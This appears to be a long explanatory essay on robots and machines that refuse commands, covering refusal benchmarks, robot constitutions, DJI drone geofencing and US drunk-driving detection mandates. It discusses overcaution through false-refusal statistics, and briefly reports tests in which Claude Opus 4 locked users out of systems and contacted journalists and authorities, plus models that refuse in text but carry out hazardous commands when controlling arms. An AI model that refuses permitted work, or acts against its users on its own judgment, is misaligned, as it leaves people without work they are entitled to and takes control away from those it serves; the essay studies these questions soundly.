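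Even so, the robot's question is a plausible cause. Jackson and Williams explain that robots typically ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the action is permissible. In a robot built this way, sound moral rules would not prevent the misleading question. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) propose that the robot check each possible meaning of the order before it replies. It would then have no reason to ask which computer to knock over if it may not knock over either one.

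That design would require the robot to object or refuse sooner, which again raises the worry about its influence. Jackson and Williams hope that a tactful objection would strengthen the norm, but their 2019 experiment included neither a tactful objection nor a robot that silently knocked the computer over. People watching the silent robot might have concluded that its action was acceptable, even though it said nothing about right and wrong.

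## Tests of how often robots refuse wrongly

A robot that objects sooner, as Jackson and Williams propose, will also object to more harmless orders unless its judgement is good. Researchers can measure that judgement by giving a robot, or the program that would control one, commands that it clearly should or should not refuse, and counting its mistakes.

### Two errors of one decision

A false refusal and a missed refusal usually come from the same decision. The robot estimates how risky a command is, say from 0 to 1, and refuses if the estimate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it refuses only when danger is nearly certain, so it misses less certain hazards. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 catches most of those hazards, but the robot then also refuses to carry a kettle past a child who is in no danger. Since moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, reducing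 both requires a better estimate, for instance from a sensor that detects whether the stove is hot.

An example with invented numbers shows why false refusals are hard to keep down. A household robot receives 1,000 commands, of which it should refuse 10. It catches 95% of those 10 and wrongly refuses 5% of the other 990. On average, that makes 9.5 right refusals and 49.5 wrong ones, so about 84% of its refusals are mistakes. In general:

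share of refusals that are mistakes = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb]

Here, b is the share of commands that the robot should refuse, c is the share of those that it correctly refuses, and f is the share of harmless commands that it wrongly refuses. The result is poor because b is so small, which is also why cars give so many false alarms.

If the robot wrongly refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, about 34% of its refusals would be mistakes. This assumes it still catches 95% of the dangerous ones, which would take better judgement. If the designers only loosened the threshold, the robot would catch fewer dangerous commands, perhaps 70%.

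| Invented robot | Right refusals | Wrong refusals | Missed refusals | Refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 49.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Better judgement | 9.5 | 4.95 | 0.5 | 34% |
| Looser threshold | 7 | 4.95 | 3 | 41% |

The best threshold for refusing depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the chance that a command is harmful, M the loss from a missed refusal and F the loss from a false one. The average loss is p × M from obeying and (1 − p) × F from refusing, so the robot should refuse when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed refusal is 99 times as bad as a false one, this threshold is 1%, and if it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

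*CATWAY* (2026) treats acting, asking and refusing as three options, and argues that existing decision systems for robots do not tie their thresholds to such costs. It also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something to one that refuses, which suggests that F is not negligible. A robot can avoid both errors by asking, but asking interrupts the user.

### The Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark

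A benchmark is a standard test that lets researchers compare systems. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No: The Empathic Ethical Disobedience Benchmark*, built one for refusal. (The firefighting study has a similar title but is separate work.) In their computer simulation, a robot receives a series of commands from a simulated person and chooses one of seven actions each time:

1. Comply.
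2. Refuse without a reason.
3. Refuse with a neutral explanation.
4. Refuse with an explanation that expresses concern (an empathic refusal).
5. Refuse with an explanation and offer something safer (a constructive refusal).
6. Ask for clarification.
7. Propose an alternative without refusing first.

The robot does not know a command's true risk. It sees an estimate, which is the true risk plus a random error. Asking for clarification halves the typical size of that error. The simulation also keeps track of the person's mood and trust, and updates trust after each action:

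new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain for a safe outcome − loss for a violation + gain for an explanation

In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, λ is the share of trust that fades at each step. The formula adds trust when a robot explains its refusal, whether or not the refusal was sensible. The simulation was therefore almost certain to produce the result they report, that explanations help sustain trust.

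In one survey, 54 people, mostly in Ukraine and aged 22 on average, read ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a risky command. In one story, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot obeys, refuses with an expression of concern (the empathic refusal), or refuses and offers to bring a dolly (the constructive refusal). On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 2.84 for obeying, 6.11 for the empathic refusal and 6.20 for the constructive one. Participants rated the constructive refusal as the safest response.

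Every command in the stories was clearly risky, so respondents never rated a false refusal. The survey therefore can't show how much trust a robot would lose by declining to carry an ordinary crate, which a test of refusal also needs to measure. Respondents didn't rate refusals without a reason either, although the simulation includes an effect of such refusals on the person's mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that they modelled the effects of asking and proposing alternatives without observing how people react to them.

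### A problem with the threshold

The simulated person's trust and mood also change the refusal threshold, τ:

τ = τ₀ + c₁(1 − trust) + c₂(1 − mood)

The threshold τ starts at τ₀ = 0.5, and the simulation keeps it between 0 and 1. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood raises the threshold, "biasing toward refusal". But their simple comparison rule refuses when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so raising the threshold should make refusals rarer.

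If c₁ is 0.5 and the person's mood is at its best, a fall in trust from 1 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot then carries out a command with an estimated risk of 0.7, which it would have refused before. Kuzmenko and Shvai also call τ a "risk tolerance", which fits the equation but not their account of its effect.

The benchmark uses the same threshold to decide which refusals were justified, so the problem also affects its scores. Reversing the equation would make it match the text, but an overloaded crate is equally dangerous whether or not the supervisor trusts the robot. Low trust may be a reason to explain a refusal more carefully, but it's a poor reason to change which commands should be refused.

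### Results by method

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four programs that learned by trial and error, using a score that rewarded progress and penalised harm. One was a standard learner, and another had a memory of earlier steps. A "masked" version could not choose to obey when the risk was high, and a "budgeted" version had a limit on violations. The researchers tested the programs first with the kinds of simulated people used in training, then with unfamiliar personalities and with disturbances such as less reliable risk estimates.

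| Program | Harm: familiar | Harm: stress | Refusals per session: familiar | Refusals per session: stress | F1: familiar | F1: stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Masked | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Budgeted | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

"Harm" is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then caused a violation. It leaves out risky commands that the robot obeyed without causing a violation, so it understates missed refusals. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the robot's refusals that were justified with the share of commands deserving refusal that it refused. The robot in the invented example would have an F1 of 0.28 at first and 0.78 with better judgement.

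The paper's abstract claims that masking "eliminates" unsafe compliance, but the masked program still caused harm in 1.3% of risky cases, and in 8.3% under stress. All four programs refused much more often under stress, yet they also caused harm more often. A stricter threshold alone would not increase both, so the programs probably also got worse at telling risky cases from safe ones.

A standard learner prevented more harm than a simple rule with a fixed threshold, but it wrongly refused about four commands per session, compared with about one for the rule. The rule refused 10.6 times per session, and 91% of its refusals were justified, but 25.8% of risky commands ended in harm. The learner cut that share to 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per session, and only 78% of those refusals were justified.

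Removing the options to ask and to propose an alternative worsened the results most. With familiar people, the standard program's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46 and harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, although the program refused about as often as before. This supports the idea that a robot should be able to ask before it decides, at least in a simulation where asking always improves its estimate.

Average trust was between 0.94 and 0.99 with familiar people and between 0.46 and 0.58 under stress. These scores come from a formula, since no real person gave the programs an order. The benchmark defines "balanced" trust as about 0.70, so by its own standard the scores near 1 show too much trust. That level is the average of the survey ratings, including those for the robot that obeyed dangerous orders.

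### Robot constitutions

Other researchers test the large AI models that could control a robot. Designers can guide such a model with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that they put into its instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models write the rules. Given a photograph of a home or office, a model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw, and an image generator edits the photograph to show it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones.

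Further steps are to merge overlapping rules and look for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm, which would prevent that false refusal.

Some of the resulting rules concern refusal. One forbids the robot to follow "orders that are unethical or harmful", even from an authority figure. Others require it to follow instructions carefully, obtain consent before acting, and report hazards and security breaches to "the appropriate authorities". Viewers who wondered whom Sam and Riley's robot would tell might find the reporting rule worrying. Another rule forbids the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. That rule would make a home robot almost useless, although Sermanet and colleagues suggest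 that a healthcare facility might want it.

To test constitutions, which are written sets of rules for robots, researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV from altered photographs, hospital injury reports and written dilemmas. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human raters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% without a constitution and 87.7% with the top-ranked one, which has 128 rules and runs to almost 300,000 characters. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, 84.3%, because it averages the 87.7% with the score from a test in which the researchers told the model to swap good and bad.

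The gain of about four points may be partly due to a change in the question. With a constitution, the model only had to say whether an instruction broke the rules, which Sermanet and colleagues consider easier than judging whether it was undesirable, as the model had to do without one. The model scored 86.3% with the three-word constitution "Do no harm", so most of the accuracy seems to come from the model and not from the rules.

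These scores do not distinguish false refusals from failures to refuse. A robot that never refused anything would score 99% on the 1,000 invented household commands while missing all ten dangerous ones. A score of 87.7% could therefore come from a robot that refuses too often or one that refuses too rarely.

Sermanet and colleagues describe a false refusal from a live demonstration over video. The model correctly allowed a person to cut a banana and correctly objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion it objected to cutting the banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item that the constitution protected. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The researchers do not call that a failure, since people disagree about using animals for food, so whether it counts as a false refusal depends on who labels the answers.

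*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion test, had a model recall decisions made by machines in 824 works of fiction and invent alternatives. Three people labelled 264 possible answers to 51 questions, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. The model matched their labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution and up to 95.8% with one. The fictional machines' decisions matched only 21.2% of the time.

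The 95.8% score came from Asimov's Three Laws with one machine-written amendment, although the abstract attributes the improvement to generated constitutions. The constitutions generated from science fiction scored up to 94.2% in the main results. Leaving out answers on which the raters disagreed probably made the test easier, and the question again changed when the model had a constitution.

One rule drawn from the play *R.U.R.* allowed a robot to use violence in "immediate self-defense". The amendment process closed this loophole by narrowing the rule to exclude self-defence that might harm a person. Even so, the researchers say their constitutions are for research only and need human review before anyone uses them on a robot.

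*Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on its robot models, describes using ASIMOV questions to train and evaluate a model. The company says the results offer "some initial assurances" about the model's grasp of safety. The evaluation tested its answers to questions, which may differ from what it does when it controls a robot. A persistent user can also sometimes change whether a model refuses, and *Refusals That Bend* (2026) shows that the objects in a scene can too.

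### Harmful commands and harmless ones

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots to imagine controlling a robot and rate 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking mobility aids away from people who use them. The chatbots rejected harmful tasks more reliably when the command named the harm, as in "physical theft", than when it described the steps, as in collecting credit cards.

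The test also included ordinary tasks such as making coffee. ChatGPT and HuggingChat wrongly rejected none of these, but they also accepted more of the harmful tasks than the other models did. A loose threshold for accepting tasks would produce this pattern. One of the "acceptable" tasks was a practical joke, rearranging the keys on somebody's keyboard, so refusing it counted as an error. The viewers who disagreed about Riley's prank might also have disagreed about whether this one was acceptable.

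Azeem and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a failure to stop a harmful task, the reverse of how many readers would use the term. They treat wrongly refusing an acceptable task as undesirable but safe, and count a system as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task. That standard suits a machine that could injure someone, but wrongly refusing is not always safe. A care robot that refuses to bring medicine may harm a patient who cannot fetch it. The results come from a single run with chatbots available in December 2023, so they are a poor guide to current models.

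In a separate part of the study, two language models rated people from short descriptions. GPT-3.5 gave low trust ratings to people described as blind, mute or paralysed, and Mistral 7B rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. Azeem and colleagues did not measure whether these ratings led to refusals. If they do, a robot with a low overall error rate could still wrongly refuse some people much more often than others.

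*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured both errors on a much larger scale, with 72 models that directed a health attendant robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions. Of the 72, 44 refused less than 10%, and the worst refused 57%. If a household robot with an 11.9% rate received the 1,000 invented commands and refused all ten dangerous ones, about 92% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real figure might be lower, because the test paired its harmless instructions with harmful ones, and everyday requests may be easier to recognise as safe.

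Across all 72 models, those that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse noticeably more harmless ones. The correlation between the two rates was −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Within two model families there was a strong trade-off, with correlations of −0.89 for seven Claude models and −0.82 for seven Gemini models. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions. The trade-off may be stronger within families because related models are similarly good at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones and differ mainly in how readily they refuse, while models from different companies differ in both. Groups of seven are too small to confirm this explanation.

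Other benchmarks focus on failures to refuse dangerous commands. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, gave AI models 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the models rejected only 5 to 10% of the hazardous instructions. In a successor called AGENTSAFE, even models that perceived the scene well rejected almost none. In IS-Bench, another benchmark, models prompted to reason about safety acted more safely but finished fewer tasks.

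*BeSafe-Bench* (2026), a newer successor, tested 13 systems on websites, phones and simulated robots. The best system completed 35.19% of the tasks without a safety violation. This figure is not a refusal rate, because a system can also lose points by acting dangerously or failing to complete a task it attempts. A robot that refused every task would score zero without committing any violations.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions directly into movement. It pairs unsafe scenes with safe twins to show whether a robot recognises the danger or simply avoids certain objects. It can also generate training examples of refusal, in which the arm begins the harmless part of a task, approaches the object and then returns to its resting position. These are useful because ordinary training data mostly shows robots completing their tasks. *CATWAY* notes that models of this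 kind tend to act even on impossible requests.

### Physical robots

All the error rates so far come from text, images or simulation. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested whether models that refuse a hazardous request in writing also refuse it when they control a robot. Across the simulated tests, models refused 84% of requests when told in the text that they were directing a robot. They refused 25% when they controlled the robot by writing programs, and 18 to 19% when they moved it more directly.

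Six of the models then controlled a physical robot arm. They had refused 72% of the hazardous requests in text but refused only 18% in 612 trials with the arm. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text and GPT-6 Sol had refused 76%, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials with the arm. In simulation, the models received the same list of objects in both conditions, so missing information does not explain the gap.

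In one exception, GPT-6 Astra declined half of its trials with a toaster when it controlled the physical arm's joints, because it could not verify that the toaster was "unplugged and cool". No simulated robot controlled in the same way had given that reason. Whether such refusals are correct or false depends on the state of the toaster, which the robot had no means of checking.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) found a similar gap in a smaller test with a low-cost robot arm. The hazardous instructions included putting a knife in a toy basket. While acting, the model tried to carry out the hazardous instruction in all 15 trials. It succeeded in four and failed in the other 11 because it handled the objects badly. When the researchers asked the same model for a decision before it moved, it declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

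The model could evidently recognise the danger, since it named the harm every time it was asked. While acting, it named the harm in only 20% of its first messages, and nearly all of its cautious remarks concerned its own movements, such as how high to raise the gripper. This complicates the objection that robots do not understand what is going on. The model failed to refuse less because it could not detect the knife or recognise its danger than because the control loop never prompted it to consider harm.

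A check before the first movement is therefore promising, but 15 harmless commands are too few to show that it rarely refuses wrongly. A robot with the 5% false refusal rate of the invented example would accept all 15 about 46% of the time. The researchers would need about 600 harmless commands in a row without a false refusal to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%.

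## Machines in use that decline or limit their operators' commands

A wrong refusal matters more to a customer who has paid for the machine, or to a firefighter who needs a drone in the air, than to researchers in a laboratory, who rarely lose a day's work over it. No maker of a home or service robot appears to publish a list of orders its robot will decline as wrong, so the closest examples are simpler machines and AI software. For about a decade, the most common drones in the United States would not fly in places their manufacturer had ruled out. A 2021 US law also calls for cars that stop drunk people from driving, although the regulator has found none on sale that can do this reliably.

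### Drones that would not enter a no-fly zone

The Chinese company DJI makes 70% to 80% of the drones flying in the United States, according to Commercial UAV News. In 2013, DJI introduced geofencing, which compares a drone's GPS position with a map of restricted areas. By default, the drone would not take off inside a restricted area or fly into one, whatever the pilot did with the controls.

DJI voluntarily restricted where its drones could fly and chose the zones itself. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, the company announced an update that would disable its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and restrict flights around more than 10,000 airports. DJI called the update mandatory, but Kedmey (2015) reported that owners of most models would not have to install it.

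DJI also decided who could lift the block. Later in 2015 it began letting owners with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves, as Fortune (2015) reported. For the strictest zones, pilots had to apply to DJI, and an employee reviewed every application. Pilots had to apply even if they already had permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace and can approve many flights near airports automatically. A roof inspector with FAA clearance for a particular hour could still lose the job if DJI did not unlock the drone in time.

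DJI removed these blocks in the United States on 13 January 2025. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show FAA data and that the former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". Pilots near one now get an alert, which they can dismiss and keep flying. The company had begun the same change in the United Kingdom and several EU countries a year earlier.

Pilots who tick DJI's box to dismiss the alert still need separate FAA approval for the flight to be legal, as DroneXL (2025), a news site for drone pilots, pointed out.

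### DJI's reasons and the critics' reply

DJI mainly argued that the pilot is responsible for the flight. In a second statement, it noted that regulators had never required geofencing, preferring training, automated flight approvals and Remote ID, a signal that works like a licence plate and lets the authorities identify a drone in the air. PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025) repeats a remark in which Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, compared the drone to a light aircraft: "Your Cessna [plane] does not prevent you from flying anywhere."

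In Hollister's interview, *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying*, Welsh said that geofencing had never been able to stop a determined offender, who could wrap the drone in tin foil to block GPS. He also said that false refusals had delayed firefighters, who spent "precious minutes or hours" getting a drone unlocked after travelling to help a neighbouring area. His colleague Wayne Baker gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather.

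Hollister asked whether anyone had died or been injured because of such a delay. DJI could not name a case, though Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances. That inference is plausible because DJI has listed more than 1,000 people reportedly saved with the help of drones, but it does not document any actual harm.

The company may have had other motives. Welsh said that the burden on staff had been "growing exponentially" but that saving money was not the focus of the decision. DJI also faced a possible ban on new products in the United States, but it denied that politics had played any part.

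DJI dropped even the block over the White House, where few pilots would have a legitimate reason to fly, so false refusals do not explain why it removed every block. Welsh said the company had considered keeping some zones but decided that this would still take responsibility away from the operator. That reason concerns who should have authority over the drone, and it would apply even if the blocks DJI kept prevented accidents and inconvenienced almost nobody.

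The best-placed critic was Brendan Schulman, who had once held Welsh's job. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. He was especially worried about pilots who know little about airspace rules. Some drone users welcomed the responsibility, while others feared that untrained beginners could now fly near an airport by ticking a box. Companies that sell defences against drones also predicted more incidents, but they had a commercial interest in saying so.

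Several reports linked the decision to an accident in Los Angeles. On 9 January 2025, four days before the change, a small DJI drone hit an aircraft that was fighting wildfires and damaged its wing. Because the old system was still in place, the accident shows how the blocks could fail, not what happens without them. Welsh explained that DJI had let pilots unlock the zone over the fires themselves because firefighters needed to fly there too. Drones also received temporary zones only if their owners had connected them to the internet.

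The accident also exposed a gap in the alternative. Drones that weigh less than 250 grams do not have to use Remote ID, so the authorities may not be able to identify one that flies where it should not.

### Whether warnings work as well as blocks

Some evidence on this point predates the change. Wallace et al. recorded 258 flights by DJI drones over 19 days in Tampa, Florida, when DJI still had four kinds of zone:

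| Kind of zone | What the pilot met | Flights detected inside |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | A block | 0 |
| Authorization | A block that the pilot could override | 2 |
| Enhanced Warning | A warning to acknowledge | 129 |
| Warning | An informational message | 227 |

Some zones overlapped, so a flight could count in more than one row. Wallace et al. concluded that geofencing protects an area only if it restricts the flight in some way. A 2018 study from Daytona Beach reached the same conclusion, according to AVweb, an aviation news site.

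The zero is encouraging for supporters of blocks, but the other figures are harder to interpret. If Enhanced Warning Zones covered half of the places where people in Tampa like to fly, half of the flights would take place there if the warnings had no effect, and a similar share might if they had a small effect. The sensor also could not detect people who read a warning and stayed on the ground. Measuring the effect of a warning would require knowing how many people wanted to fly in each zone. The data do show that many pilots carried on after a warning. Some may have been right to do so, because a flight in a warning zone can be legal.

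Ryan Wallace later led an FAA-funded study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which predicts that ending the blocks will "likely increase incursions" into protected airspace. The researchers could not test this, because they had finished collecting data before DJI changed its system in the United States. They based the prediction partly on flights they had detected near sensitive sites, including one over a federal prison in Indiana. But those flights took place while the blocks still existed, which suggests that the blocks had not kept everyone out. DJI says there was no evidence of increased risk after the change in Europe, but its statement gives no figures.

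With the blocks gone, the United States relies more on punishing pilots after a violation. The FAA can fine a pilot up to $75,000 per violation. It lists fines for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025, ranging from $1,771 to $36,770. The largest was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire. In 2026 the FAA changed its policy to require legal action when a drone flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions. Relying on penalties gives pilots back control of their drones, but a penalty can't help the crew of an aircraft that has already been hit.

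Like the robot at Tufts, a geofenced drone recognizes a command and declines it under a rule. But it applies that rule identically to a tourist and a search team at the same spot, and the search team can't give it a reason to make an exception. The firefighters might have had less trouble with a machine that could take the purpose of a flight into account, although a tourist could then have falsely claimed to be looking for a missing child.

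### Cars that would stop a drunk driver

In the same interview, Welsh said that people would never accept a car that kept them from driving to certain places after they had permission. Congress had already ordered something comparable in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, which directs the government to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". The system may monitor how the person drives, measure the alcohol in their body, or both. It must work without the driver doing anything to start the test, which rules out the breath-test locks that courts impose on some convicted drunk drivers.

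Congress set this rule, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must work out the technical standard. The rule's purpose is undisputed. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, states that crashes involving a driver over the usual legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all US traffic deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which helped draft the measure, calls it the most important legislation in the group's history.

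Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", a phrase that combines two claims. One is that the government could turn off a car remotely. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that cars would "be controlled by the government", according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. The law contains no such requirement. Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* calls the claim untrue, and Hughes (2026) rejected it again in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, for readers who had seen it on Facebook. Representative Scott Perry argued more cautiously that once a car can shut itself down, letting the government do it remotely would not be a big technical step.

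The other claim, that the car itself could stop a person from driving, describes what the law requires. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, told the House that the dashboard would become "your judge, your jury, and your executioner". He imagined a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet and whose car then shuts down because it wrongly detects drunk driving. The Dallas Observer's *Plano US Rep Targets Anti-Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch' Tech* quotes another member of Congress, Keith Self, describing a woman whose car will not start while she is fleeing an attacker.

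MADD replied that the law affects only people who choose to drive while drunk or high, and that the claim about a government-controlled switch is false. The first point would be true only if the technology made no mistakes, and the second answers DeSantis but not Massie. Self's example also raises a problem that better sensors could not solve, because even if the car correctly detected that the woman had been drinking, leaving her there might still be wrong.

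### Privacy, and how a driver could appeal

Some of the objections closely match those of the people who watched Sam and Riley's robot and asked what it records and whom it tells. Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) argues that many new cars already send data to manufacturers and insurers, and that the mandate would add another monitoring system. In 2022 Robert Strassburger, who leads the carmakers' group developing alcohol sensors with the government, said the data would "never leave the vehicle".

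MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the law "does not authorize" collecting, storing or sharing drivers' data, and that MADD rejects any technology that gives the police access. That does not mean the law forbids these practices, and according to the Dallas Observer, the section does not address data collection at all. The protection that MADD and Strassburger promise would therefore have to come from NHTSA's rule, other laws or the carmakers, some of which have sold drivers' data before.

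Massie also asked how a driver could challenge the car's decision. "Do you press a button on the dashboard?" he said, in remarks reported in Blaze Media's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026). The law's definition does not specify how an override would work. A button anyone could press would be of little use, because drunk drivers would press it too. A call to a human operator might help the woman fleeing her attacker, but it would allow the remote control that other opponents fear.

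Massie himself proposed putting locks in the cars of convicted drunk drivers. NHTSA agrees that such locks work for that group. The locks also avoid most of the objections, because a court imposes them on a particular person for something that person has done. However, they cannot stop a drunk driver who has never been caught.

### The regulator's account of false alarms

NHTSA supports technology for detecting drunk drivers and expects it to have a "dramatic impact" once it is mature, but the agency also gives the most damaging assessment of the technology's current state. When NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024, it listed false alarms among the unsolved problems, along with telling drunkenness from tiredness or distraction. In its February 2026 report, it found that the error rate near the legal limit was still unacceptably high.

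The agency estimates that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year, counting both drunk drivers it fails to stop and sober ones it stops. It says it knows of no technology that is claimed to come close to this accuracy. The estimate may be too low in the long run, because Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year, and one error per thousand trips would come to 227 million. NHTSA does not show its calculation, but a smaller number would make sense for the first years, when only new cars would have the system. Since the agency cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes a year, most refusals at that error rate would be mistakes, as with the invented household robot.

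The carmakers' trade association made a similar point to NHTSA in 2024, writing that false alarms on one trip in 10,000 could still cause problems for thousands of sober drivers every day.

The agency also has to decide what the car should do when it detects alcohol or impairment. Refusing to start probably wouldn't create a new danger, but stopping in a motorway lane could cause the kind of crash that the law is meant to prevent.

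### Where the mandate stands

The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed the deadline, and its 2026 report gives no date for a proposal.

Opponents have tried to stop the rule in Congress. On 22 January 2026 the House rejected Massie's amendment to cut off its funding by 268 votes to 164, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Fifty-seven Republicans voted against it. In April, Representative Chip Roy of Texas tried to repeal the mandate through an amendment to a surveillance bill. Opponents had more success on 4 June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 for a spending bill that would block money for developing the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). The bill still had to go to the full House.

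According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), NHTSA had still issued no regulation by 24 October 2026. The public has therefore been arguing about a machine that almost nobody has used. The objections show what people fear from such a car, and they might strengthen or weaken once drivers had experience with one.

This car would resemble an ethical robot even less than the drone does, because it would assess only the driver, not the order. It would respond the same way to "Take me home from the bar" and "get me away from this man" because the system has no way to compare the danger of driving with the danger of staying.

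### A limit that the driver can override

The European Union took a milder approach to speeding. Since July 2024, it has required all new cars sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which reads road signs or uses a digital map to work out the speed limit. Depending on the design, the system warns the driver with a sound or vibration, pushes back against the driver's foot, or reduces engine power. The driver can always go faster by pressing harder on the accelerator, and can switch the system off until the next time the car starts.

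The European system discourages speeding but does not prevent it. Its errors are also much less serious. If the camera misreads a sign, the driver hears an unnecessary beep or feels the pedal resist, and can carry on. The same design would be a poor fit for drunk driving because it relies on the driver's judgment, which may be impaired in the cases the American system is meant to address.

### AI software that reports its users

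AI models come closer to weighing an order on ethical grounds. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic published safety tests of its model Claude Opus 4. In some tests, the model had tools such as email, was told to take initiative, and found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It then sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities.

When an Anthropic researcher described this on social media, many people objected that nobody could trust a tool that might report them because of a misunderstanding. He replied that the behaviour had appeared in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions, and was not part of normal use. His reply addressed the fear that the product was already informing on customers, but left open whether a model should ever do so and how it could tell real fraud from a misleading set of files.

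Reporting a user also goes further than refusing a command. A user can argue with a model that declines to falsify a document, but may learn about its email to the police too late to correct it. A person could reasonably want a robot to refuse such a command and still object strongly to one that reports the user.

### When the maker refuses and the machine does not

A dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was mainly about a contract rather than a machine declining orders. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence officials objected that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court.

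Contract terms bind the customer whether or not the software can recognise a forbidden use. A model might help with prohibited surveillance because each request looks like ordinary data analysis, but the customer would still have broken the agreement. The model might also refuse a harmless request that the contract allows. Contract terms affect the department, which can negotiate them before it signs or find another supplier, whereas a refusal affects an analyst who has usually had no part in those negotiations and has to deal with it in the middle of a job.

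DJI's geofence combined the two kinds of limit. The company set a policy on where customers should fly and built it into the drone, so a firefighter who had never discussed the policy with anyone encountered it at take-off.

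## Arguments over who decides what a robot may refuse

People disagree about whether manufacturers should decide, as DJI did, what their customers' machines will refuse to do. Surveys and error rates are relevant, but the disagreement also depends on people's views on ownership, consent and power.

### Mistaken and malicious orders

In Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz argued in January 2017 that people should worry less about disobedient machines than about the humans who command them. Their argument has roughly this form:

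1. People give robots mistaken, careless and sometimes malicious orders.
2. A robot that carries out such an order can injure people or damage property.
3. A robot can recognise some of these orders before it acts.
4. Therefore, robots should be able to refuse.

In their example of a mistaken order, a man is late for a meeting and his self-driving car has slowed down because of black ice. He is reading his notes, doesn't notice the road and demands more speed. The car obeys, spins and hits an oncoming vehicle. Refusing would have served the man's own purpose and protected the people in the other car, who had no say in the order.

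In the malicious case, a disgruntled employee who knows what a factory robot cannot sense tricks it into wrecking the factory, perhaps making it look like a malfunction. This is weaker support for refusal, because the employee exploits the robot's limits, and a robot that checks its orders has limits too. The robot at Tufts, for example, walked off a table because someone promised to catch it. A saboteur could also fake a hazard to make a cautious robot refuse to work.

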